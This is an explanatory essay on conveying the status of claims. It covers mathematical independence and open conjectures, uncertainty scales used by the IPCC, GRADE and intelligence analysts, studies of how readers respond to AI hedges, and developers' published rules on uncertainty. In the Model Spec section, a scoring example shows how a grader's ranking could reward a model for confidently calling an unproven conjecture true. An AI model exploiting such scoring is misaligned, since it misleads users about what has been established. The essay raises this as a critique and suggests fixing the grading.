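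If the conjecture is false, some even number N above 2 is not a sum of two primes. There are only finitely many ways to split N into two whole numbers, and for each of them a calculation can show that at least one part is not prime. PA can carry out any finite calculation of this kind, so it can prove that N is an exception and therefore refute the conjecture.

If PA cannot refute Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because nobody has shown that PA cannot refute it. But a proof that the conjecture is independent of PA would also prove the conjecture, using assumptions that go beyond PA. In his 2003 survey *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?*, Aaronson notes that the hero of the novel *Uncle Petros and Goldbach's Conjecture* misses this point when he wonders whether the conjecture is independent. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it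 said that Goldbach's conjecture "may be undecidable, so it may have no answer".

The argument works for any statement of the form "every whole number passes this test", if a computer can carry out the test. This form isn't always obvious. The Riemann hypothesis concerns complex numbers, but Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to a statement about divisors. The statement is that, for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + eᴴ ln H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. So even before November 2026, a proof that the Riemann hypothesis was independent of PA would have shown that the hypothesis was true.

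The argument fails for the twin prime conjecture, because no finite search could show that a given pair of twin primes is the last. The conjecture could therefore be false even if PA cannot refute it, so a proof that it is independent of PA would not show whether it is true.

A stronger version of the conjecture avoids this problem. Aaronson's example is the claim that there are always at least log log log n twin primes below n. If this failed for some n, a computer could find the failure by counting, so the argument about Goldbach's conjecture also applies here, but only to the stronger statement.

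### Could P versus NP be independent?

P versus NP is like the twin prime conjecture in this respect. "P does not equal NP" means that, for every program and every polynomial time limit, the program fails to solve some puzzle in time. If P equals NP, some program never fails, but no finite number of tests can show that. A proof of independence would therefore not directly show which answer is right.

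So far, researchers have proved independence only from axioms much weaker than PA. In 1995 Alexander Razborov showed that certain weak systems of arithmetic cannot prove a stronger form of P ≠ NP, assuming that some widely used cryptographic ideas are sound. This result gives little evidence about ZFC. Aaronson notes that one of those systems cannot even express a simple counting argument that most functions are hard to compute.

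There is also an obstacle to proving independence from PA itself. Apart from Gödel's original method, the known techniques show that a statement is independent even if you add to PA every true statement of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. Goodstein's theorem is independent in this strong sense.

The obstacle involves *circuits*. A circuit is a network of logical operations that handles inputs of one fixed length. Let A be the statement that no circuit with n^(log n) operations can solve a standard NP-complete problem on inputs of length n. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ operations, while trying all 2ⁿ possibilities takes about 10³⁰¹. A computer could in principle test A one length at a time by trying every circuit, so A has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. A also implies that P does not equal NP.

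If A is true, then adding it to PA is enough to prove P ≠ NP, and the known techniques cannot show that P versus NP is independent of PA. Surprisingly small circuits could solve NP-complete problems if A were false. Aaronson thinks A is very likely true if P does not equal NP. This doesn't show that P versus NP has a proof in PA, because someone might invent a new technique for showing independence.

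In a later blog post, *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, Aaronson accepts that P versus NP might be independent of the usual axioms but considers this "rather unlikely". An assistant could say: "P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. It might be independent of the standard axioms, but no proof of that is publicly known."

### Does the continuum hypothesis have a truth value?

Aaronson is certain that P ≠ NP is either true or false, but less certain that the continuum hypothesis is. In a 2003 survey, he suggests that a mathematical question has a definite answer if and only if you can phrase it in terms of a physical process you can imagine. In *Floating in Platonic heaven*, he gives the example of a computer that tests even numbers one by one and halts if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. No program could test the continuum hypothesis this way, because it would have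 to search through every set of real numbers for one of intermediate size. This is a reason to treat the continuum hypothesis differently from the other two questions, but only for people who accept Aaronson's test, and many set theorists don't.

Gödel thought that there is one universe of sets, in which the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, and that ZFC describes that universe incompletely. On this view, independence shows that mathematicians need better axioms. Gödel proposed *large cardinal axioms*, which assert that there are infinite sets far larger than any ZFC can prove to exist. These axioms have settled many questions that ZFC leaves open, but not the continuum hypothesis. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that forcing can make it true or false while preserving the standard large cardinals.

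Popular accounts can miss this result. Nautilus' *How a Hypothesis Can Be Neither True Nor False* suggests that large cardinal axioms might decide the hypothesis, and says that nobody has reached a firm conclusion yet. Its title, however, overstates what is known by presenting one philosophical position as if it followed from the mathematics. The article itself allows that new axioms might show the hypothesis to be true or false.

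If you accept large cardinals, forcing cannot change the answer to any question about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. W. Hugh Woodin has looked for further axioms that would give the same stability one level higher, where the continuum hypothesis can be stated. Woodin proved that, assuming large cardinals and an unproved statement called the Strong Ω Conjecture, such axioms exist and all of them make the hypothesis false. One of them, (∗), implies that there is exactly one size of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers.

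This is a serious argument against the hypothesis, but it depends on the unproved conjecture and on the idea that stability is a sign of truth. Woodin's work also supports the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later candidate for a final axiom, compatible with all large cardinals, that would make the continuum hypothesis true. Similar candidates would make it false, and set theorists would need a further reason to choose between them.

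Joel David Hamkins doubts that there is a single universe of sets. On this *multiverse* view, the universes that Gödel and Cohen built are as legitimate as the ones they started from. The continuum hypothesis is true in some universes and false in others, and set theorists already know a great deal about how to move between them. Someone who holds this view can say that the question has been answered, because there is no single real universe in which the hypothesis remains to be settled.

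One difficulty for the multiverse view is deciding which universes to include. If every system that obeys ZFC counts, and a statement is true only if it holds in all of them and false only if it holds in none, then the statement that ZFC is consistent is neither true nor false. But the view assumes that ZFC is consistent, because otherwise no such systems exist. Goldbach's conjecture would also have no truth value if it turned out to be independent of ZFC, even though its independence would mean that no even number is an exception. People who prefer a multiverse can avoid this by including fewer universes, but they then have to explain why some questions have definite answers and the continuum hypothesis doesn't.

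Solomon Feferman argued that the continuum hypothesis is not a definite mathematical question, because the concept of an "arbitrary set of real numbers" is not clear enough. His objection differs from that of Hamkins, who holds that there are several clear concepts of set, which give different answers. A supporter of Gödel could reply that mathematicians reason about arbitrary sets of real numbers all the time without running into contradictions, though that shows only that the concept is usable.

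The hypothesis might also have a truth value that no convincing axiom settles. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose view Prelević (2021) discusses in *The Chalmers Trilemma Re-examined*, allows for this possibility. In that case, Chalmers would add the hypothesis or its negation to the list of basic truths. Prelević finds Chalmers's overall answer unsatisfactory.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers whether the continuum hypothesis has a determinate truth value. Of the 478 who gave an answer, 38% accepted or leaned towards "determinate", 29% chose "indeterminate" and 34% gave some other response. These figures exclude everyone who skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it. Among everyone who saw the question, 16% chose "determinate" and 12% chose "indeterminate".

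The respondents were philosophers of all kinds, and few specialise in set theory, so the survey shows that philosophers are divided but not what set theorists think. Respondents were also asked whether the hypothesis has a truth value, not whether it is true, so an assistant shouldn't report that 38% of philosophers believe the continuum hypothesis.

### Does the dispute extend to whole numbers?

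Someone who doubts that the continuum hypothesis has an answer could ask why arithmetic is any different. Peano arithmetic also leaves many statements unsettled, and you can add any one of them or its negation to the axioms without creating a contradiction. Cheng asks when there is good reason to prefer one over the other.

Consistency alone is a weak reason to accept an axiom. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, you can add the claim "PA is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. The new axioms imply that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA, and that this number is greater than a billion, or any other number you can name. Cheng gives several reasons to reject these axioms, including that they prove their own inconsistency and that they prove something false about ordinary whole numbers.

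For other statements, Cheng argues that the strength of the reasons depends on which axioms are needed to prove them:

- **Provable in ZFC.** There is decisive reason to accept these statements. The Paris–Harrington principle is an example.
- **Provable with smaller large cardinals.** Anyone who accepts these axioms has strong reason to accept the statements. The axioms are less widely accepted than ZFC, but Cheng considers them well justified.
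- **Provable only with very large cardinals.** There is no decisive reason yet, because mathematicians still disagree about the axioms.

Both of the last two groups have members. Harvey Friedman has found statements about finite objects that ZFC cannot prove, assuming that certain large cardinal axioms are consistent. Critics question whether these statements are natural, since Friedman was looking for examples of independence. Cheng replies that the statements still show that questions about whole numbers can depend on disputed axioms about infinite sets. Cheng thinks this casts doubt on the claim that people have a perfectly clear idea of the whole numbers.

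That conclusion is less convincing for statements of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, including one that Friedman announced in 2025. If such a statement is false, a finite calculation would show it. People may lack a good reason to believe either answer, but that doesn't make both answers equally correct. Cheng's proposal concerns what people are justified in accepting, and is compatible with every such statement being either true or false.

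An assistant should not say that an independent statement about whole numbers has no answer. It can say which axioms prove the statement and how widely mathematicians accept them. Cheng treats the continuum hypothesis as a harder case, because even the standard large cardinal axioms don't settle it.

### An answer about the continuum hypothesis

If someone asks whether the continuum hypothesis is true, an assistant should state the independence theorem without "probably" or "mathematicians believe". The condition that ZFC is consistent belongs to the theorem and doesn't express doubt about it. The disagreement begins only with the question of truth:

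If the standard axioms of mathematics, called ZFC, are consistent, they can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. Kurt Gödel showed that they cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. People still disagree about whether it is true or false in some further sense. Some set theorists are looking for new axioms that would settle it, and others think the question has no single answer.

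## How is certainty graded outside mathematics, and do readers understand the words?

Claims outside mathematics, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, cannot be proved from axioms, so they rest on evidence and expert scrutiny. These give degrees of support, and new observations can always change the conclusion. Climate scientists, medical researchers and intelligence analysts have each written scales for reporting how well supported a claim is. Experiments show that readers often misunderstand the words on such scales.

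### What takes the place of proof

Truth, support, expert belief and a speaker's confidence are also distinct outside mathematics, but the line between evidence and proof is less sharp there. No number of successful checks can prove Goldbach's conjecture, but observations of smokers eventually settled whether smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers are roughly 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get the disease, and the risk rises with the number of cigarettes smoked. An assistant can therefore state without a hedge that smoking causes lung cancer.

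The nearest thing to a conjecture is a hypothesis that experts favour but nobody has tested directly. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint radiation. Most physicists expect he was right, because the calculation combines two well-tested theories, but nobody has detected this radiation from a black hole. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would be about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than the background radiation that fills space. An assistant should say both that most physicists expect the radiation to exist and that nobody has detected it from a black hole.

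For other questions, the data don't exist yet. There is good evidence of an ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, but no spacecraft has sampled it, so nobody knows whether anything lives there. This is an open question in the ordinary sense, and observations could answer it.

Some questions depend partly on values. Researchers can use trials to estimate how many deaths from breast cancer regular screening prevents among women in their forties, and how many false alarms and unnecessary treatments it causes, but not how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death. Two people could accept the same figures and still make different choices, so an assistant that answers "the science is uncertain" misdescribes their disagreement. It should give the figures, with their uncertainty, and say which part of the decision depends on what the person cares about.

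Many philosophical questions, such as whether moral claims can be true, have no decisive experiment or agreed set of axioms to settle them. Philosophers can still show that a position is inconsistent or has an unwelcome consequence that its supporters overlooked. An assistant can report such results firmly while leaving the main question open.

### Rival theories that predict the same observations

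Quantum mechanics predicts the results of experiments extremely well, but physicists disagree about what it implies about the world. According to the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in a separate branch of the universe. According to Bohmian mechanics, only one result occurs, and particles always have definite positions and are guided by a wave. The two predict the same observations for non-relativistic quantum mechanics, provided that the particles in Bohmian mechanics start with a particular statistical distribution.

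Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics are different accounts that fit the same observations. This resembles the independence of the continuum hypothesis, which holds in some universes of sets that obey ZFC and fails in others. More experiments of the usual kind won't show which account of quantum mechanics is right, so people who want an answer have to appeal to something else, such as simplicity.

However, the axioms of ZFC are fixed, so independence from them is permanent, while the list of observations keeps growing. No theorem guarantees that future experiments will agree with quantum mechanics, and if they don't, one account may be easier to repair than the other. There may also be a third account that nobody has thought of.

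The comparison also fails for some theories that people call interpretations. In *objective collapse* theories, the wave sometimes collapses at random, which should produce slight effects such as extra heat or radiation. Experiments have ruled out some versions. An assistant should therefore not say that "no experiment can distinguish the interpretations of quantum mechanics". It can say that many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics make the same predictions for ordinary quantum experiments, and that physicists disagree about which, if either, is right.

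### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate change research, uses one scale for the probability of an outcome and another for the quality of the support behind a finding. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define both in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

The *likelihood* scale gives each phrase a range of probabilities:

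| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is "likely" as well as "very likely".

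The *confidence* scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Confidence here is not a probability. It is the authors' judgement of how sound a finding is, and they reach it in steps. First they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. What they may say next depends on the combination:

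- **Robust evidence and high agreement.** They give a level of confidence or a probability.
- **Only one of the two.** They do the same if they can, and otherwise report the two ratings, as in "robust evidence, medium agreement".
- **Limited evidence and low agreement.** They report only the two ratings.

More evidence and more agreement raise confidence, but no formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level. Authors should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high.

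Keeping the scales separate prevents the common mistake of using a 50% probability to express ignorance. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and the evidence for that figure is excellent, but someone who says there is a 50% chance of life on Europa may only mean that they have no idea. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

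Two other rules have close parallels in mathematics. If one finding depends on another, authors should assess the two separately, much as a mathematician separates a conditional theorem from its assumption. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact, without a hedge. The IPCC did this in 2021, when it said it was "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

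The IPCC's system is hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a 2020 article, reports criticism that IPCC authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear. If specialists with written instructions have this difficulty, an assistant shouldn't expect its users to know the difference between "high confidence" and "very likely".

### GRADE: how good is the medical evidence?

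Many medical organisations use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It rates how certain reviewers can be that the true effect of a treatment is close to the estimate from the available studies. GRADE's developers also recommend standard wording for each level:

| Certainty | Meaning | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate | "The drug reduces strokes" |
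| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | "The drug probably reduces strokes" |
| Low | It may be substantially different | "The drug may reduce strokes" |
| Very low | It is probably substantially different | "The evidence is very uncertain" |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of "high", because chance decides who gets the treatment. Evidence from studies that only observe people traditionally starts at "low". Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, disagree with each other, concern patients or outcomes other than those in question, or give imprecise results, or if unfavourable results seem to be missing. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

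Evidence that starts with a low GRADE rating can end with a higher one. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer starts at "low" because it comes from observational studies. But reviewers can raise a rating by two levels when a risk is more than five times as high in exposed people as in others, and smokers' risk of lung cancer is far higher than that.

GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A panel can be certain about the effects of breast screening and still make only a weak recommendation, because women differ in how they weigh the benefits and harms. An assistant can likewise separate its certainty about the facts from the strength of its recommendation when a question depends partly on values.

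In GRADE, "may" means that the evidence is weak, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the effect is improbable. "The drug may reduce strokes, but the evidence comes from two small trials" avoids this problem.

### Estimative words in intelligence analysis

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, was thinking of odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

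Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) tells this story and proposes a remedy with five probability bands, each with a central figure and a margin. "Almost certain", for example, means 93%, give or take about 6 points. Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose chances nobody can estimate, and wanted writers never to modify it with words like "serious" or "distinct".

Kent's essay also separates three kinds of statement about a new airfield. A photograph shows that it exists. Military aircraft parked there indicate that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. Whether its owners will extend the runways may be unknowable, because they may not have decided yet. When a user asks about a future decision, "They haven't announced a decision, and may not have made one" is more useful than "I don't know", because it tells the user that there may not be an answer yet.

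Many of Kent's colleagues ignored or resisted the scheme. A companion survey by David Wark asked analysts and policy officials what percentages they attached to 41 expressions. They broadly agreed about "likely" and "probable", but not about "possible", "might" or "we believe", which Kent had listed as a synonym for "probable". Policy officials consistently gave lower figures than analysts did, just as the State Department official had in 1951.

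The problem outlasted Kent. According to the National Intelligence University, the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes included statements of confidence that it didn't explain. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require reviews of how agencies express uncertainty. The present rules are in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives seven bands, which differ from both Kent's and the IPCC's:

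| Phrase | IPCC | Kent | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | – | 87–99% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | – | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| About an even chance | 33–66% | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–40% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | – | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance | – | 2–12%, as "almost certainly not" | 1–5% |

An event with a probability of 60% is "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scale. An assistant that repeats "likely" from one of these sources should therefore give the probability range, so that readers can tell which scale applies.

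Like the IPCC, ICD 203 separates the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement. It goes further and forbids analysts to put both in the same sentence. Analysts must also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would change the judgement. They must not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

### How readers interpret the IPCC's words

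*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers interpret words according to definitions like these. In the study, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one saying that heatwaves would "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the report's authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they could have meant.

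The volunteers were in four groups. One saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the official range beside each phrase, and the fourth saw a narrower range.

When the sentences didn't include numerical ranges, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, though the IPCC defines it as at least 90%. The table of definitions helped only a little. Among people who could consult it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the official one, compared with 3% of those without it.

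Printing ranges beside the words reduced the share of estimates outside the definitions from 53% to 41%. The median estimates also moved in the right direction:

| Phrase | IPCC definition in 2007 | Median without ranges | Median with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

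Without numerical ranges, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Confusing wording may be part of the reason. To get enough examples, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the sentences, producing phrases such as "it is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Double negatives like this are hard to follow whatever the probability. This problem doesn't affect the result for "very likely".

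A much larger study gave similar results. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than IPCC authors intended. Fordham University reports that the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%. For the most extreme phrases, printing the probability ranges alongside them doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the definition.

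Another remedy is to change the definitions to match how readers use the words. Budescu and colleagues based new ranges on how Americans said they used the words, then compared them with the answers of British and Australian readers. About 40% of those answers matched the new ranges, against 26% for the IPCC's. Most answers still fell outside the new ranges, so Budescu recommends always printing a range alongside the word.

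### What hedges do in AI answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in those answers. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen answer or, for short trivia answers, to the judgement that the answer was true. The 301 participants saw only the model's written answers and estimated how likely each was to be correct.

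Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, the model's confidence was higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People reading the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the correct one only 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence therefore contained information about their reliability that readers didn't get from the explanations. People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions.

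In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with these phrases, as it should. But it also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation can therefore partly cancel the hedge before it.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and found that people judged the model's answers considerably more accurately. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however, because most of them knew too little to correct the model. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and the questions were harder than usual for them. But the effect of length comes from how people read, so it may well persist with newer models.

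Hedges also affect whether people act on an answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had similar effects, but these were weaker and not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether impersonal hedges work.

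*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, measured reliance on many phrases in a simulated trivia task:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
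| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The first two phrases had the same effect, although only one is personal. Both contain "maybe", which may matter more than the grammatical subject. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, people relied on "It's most likely" as often as on "I am sure".

These studies measure how hedges affect readers, not whether a model chooses the right hedge. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* that models attach different probabilities to hedges than people do. Liu and Cohan (2026) found in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* that a model's use of a hedge also varies from task to task. Laboratory results also may not carry over fully to everyday use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026)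 points out that records of real conversations show what users say next, but seldom what they believe or decide.

### Which wording conveys status best?

These experiments measured readers' probability estimates, trust and reliance. None tested whether readers could tell an open question from one the assistant had failed to answer, so the best wording for a claim's status has to be partly inferred.

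"I'm not sure" describes only the speaker, while "it's not clear" suggests that nobody has a clear answer. The medical questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment had known answers, so "it's not clear" would have been misleading, even if it had reduced reliance just as much. An assistant that is unsure of a known fact should use the first person and suggest where to look. When nobody knows the answer, as with whether there is life on Europa, it should say so.

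Writers who use an impersonal hedge should also say whose doubt they are reporting. Kent complained that words such as "apparently" and "seems" let writers avoid responsibility for a judgement. "Most physicists expect black holes to emit radiation, but nobody has detected it" is a little longer than "It seems that black holes emit radiation", but much clearer.

When someone has estimated a probability, an assistant should give the range next to the word that expresses it, as in "very likely (a 90–100% chance, according to the IPCC)". It should leave the figure out when nobody has a good basis for one, because a figure would make a guess look like a measurement. It should describe the quality of the evidence in a separate sentence and in plain terms, for example by giving the number of trials or saying that nobody has tested the claim directly.

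Naming a source helps readers check a claim, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim. An assistant should therefore cite only sources that support the claim as worded. It should also keep the explanation short, so that its length doesn't make the claim seem better established than it is.

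## What do developers' published rules require, and how could they be made exact?

A *behaviour specification* is a developer's published account of how its models should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is the constitution for its model Claude. Both companies ask their models to be honest about what they don't know. These rules deal mostly with the model's own uncertainty, but whether a claim is open, conjectural or independent depends on what people have established.

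### OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Spec's fullest guidance on stating epistemic status is its "Express uncertainty" section. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), that section opens with the rule that an assistant should mention uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The need is greater when the assistant is very unsure or when a wrong answer could do serious harm.

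The words "or should" cover a student who wants to use Goldbach's conjecture in a proof but may not realise that its status matters. Under OpenAI's test, the assistant should point out that nobody has proved the conjecture. Someone who just wants to see 100 written as a sum of two primes doesn't need the warning.

OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty. The examples in the last column are new.

| Cause | Meaning | Example |
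|---|---|---|
| Limits of knowledge or reasoning | The assistant lacks information or doubts its own reasoning | A model gives Helfgott's theorem a 70% chance of being true |
| Outdated information | The answer may have changed since the knowledge cutoff | A model trained before November 2026 answers a question about the Riemann hypothesis |
| User intent | The request is ambiguous | Someone asks about "GRH", a name for more than one hypothesis |
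| Inherent limits of the world | No definite answer is possible, as with private information | Someone asks what a country's leaders secretly intend |
| Predictions | The outcome is still uncertain | Someone asks when mathematicians will prove the extended Riemann hypothesis |

Goldbach's conjecture doesn't fit any of these causes well. It is either true or false, and an assistant can be up to date on it and understand exactly what the user wants. The conjecture lacks a proof, and OpenAI has no category for that. The continuum hypothesis comes closer to the fourth cause, but the obstacle is a particular set of axioms, not the nature of the world.

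OpenAI also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is sensible for questions with a known answer, but it can reward the wrong behaviour on open questions.

OpenAI gives no point values, so suppose a grader gives the five outcomes 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. If p is the probability that Goldbach's conjecture is true, a flat "yes" earns 2p − 2(1 − p) points on average, and a hedged "yes" earns half of that. The flat answer scores higher on average whenever p is above ½. A harsher penalty for confident wrong answers raises this threshold, but any scores in this order have a threshold below 1. If a confident wrong answer loses 100 points, the threshold is 0.99, and a model could easily assign a higher probability than that based on the heuristic evidence for Goldbach's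 conjecture.

A grader might count "nobody has proved or disproved it" as no answer, which would place it third in OpenAI's ranking. OpenAI says the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. But the ranking depends on whether an answer is true and how confident it is, not on whether anyone has established it. Graders could fix this by treating "it is open" as the right answer to an open question.

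By default, OpenAI wants an assistant to express uncertainty in conversational language and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. Its suggested phrases include "I'm not sure", "I believe" and "I was unable to solve …", and nearly all describe the speaker. OpenAI uses "I was unable to solve the problem" for a competition problem, where it is fair, but the phrase is misleading for an open problem because it suggests that a better solver would have succeeded. The default against percentages covers only the assistant's own uncertainty, so an assistant can still report the percentage range that the IPCC attaches to "very likely".

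Two of OpenAI's examples are more useful for reporting status. In one, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The assistant should search the web and give a dated estimate, and it breaks the rule if it gives the 2022 census figure as current. An assistant can use the same procedure to report whether anyone has proved a conjecture. In the other example, a user asks, "Are you conscious?" If the user presses the point, the assistant should say that people debate whether AI can have subjective experience, which describes the question's status. But OpenAI's sample answer also includes "I'm quite uncertain", which mixes the state of the debate with the speaker's own view.

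OpenAI also gives every rule a level of authority. "Express uncertainty" is a *guideline*, the weakest level, and context alone can override it. The rule against lying is one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it. It prohibits making untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. So if a user evidently wants a short answer, an assistant could leave out a hedge, but it could not call Goldbach's conjecture a theorem.

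### The revisions of 2026

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and removed outdated guidance for older models that answered without reasoning first.

The change about premises matters here because many questions assume a claim's status. "Who proved Goldbach's conjecture?" has a false premise, and "Since P ≠ NP, can I stop looking for a fast algorithm?" has an unsupported one. An assistant that answers either question as asked leaves the mistake uncorrected. The new section's title refers instead to the assistant's own limits, such as being unable to search for a recent proof.

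On 29 October OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, so the focus is again on the model. OpenAI kept its strong default that models approach questions objectively, and a model should not adopt a viewpoint merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. An author's obvious hope that a proof is correct should therefore not affect what an assistant says about it.

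The October version does contain a rule about status, although it concerns facts about the user. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) reports that a model drawing on earlier conversations must distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred. Extending this rule to facts about the world would be a natural step. The article also reports that OpenAI deleted most of its detailed rules on style and left those choices to users. A rule about what information an answer must contain would therefore fit the new Spec well, unlike one that attached a fixed label to every claim.

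Neither OpenAI's August notes nor the two accounts of the October version cited here mention conjecture or independence as categories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A rule on epistemic status therefore needs difficult examples, such as a proof that has been public for five hours. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the text describes an aim rather than how models behave.

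### Anthropic's constitution

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be *calibrated* as part of being honest. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where these conflict with the positions of official scientific or government bodies, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

Freedom to differ from official bodies helps when those bodies are slow. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, Claude could say so without waiting for the Clay Mathematics Institute to award a prize. But when an assistant and an official body disagree, the assistant may be wrong. A reader who hears only the assistant's view won't know about the disagreement, so the assistant should give both positions and say which is its own.

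Calibration allows a model that is 99.9% sure of Goldbach's conjecture to answer "yes" very confidently, because that conveys its belief accurately. But a flat "yes" can give a false impression by suggesting that a proof exists. Anthropic's rule on *non-deception* is more relevant here, since it says Claude must never try to create a false impression, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implications. However, the rule concerns only what Claude tries to do, so a model that doesn't notice how the listener will understand "yes" can mislead them without breaking it.

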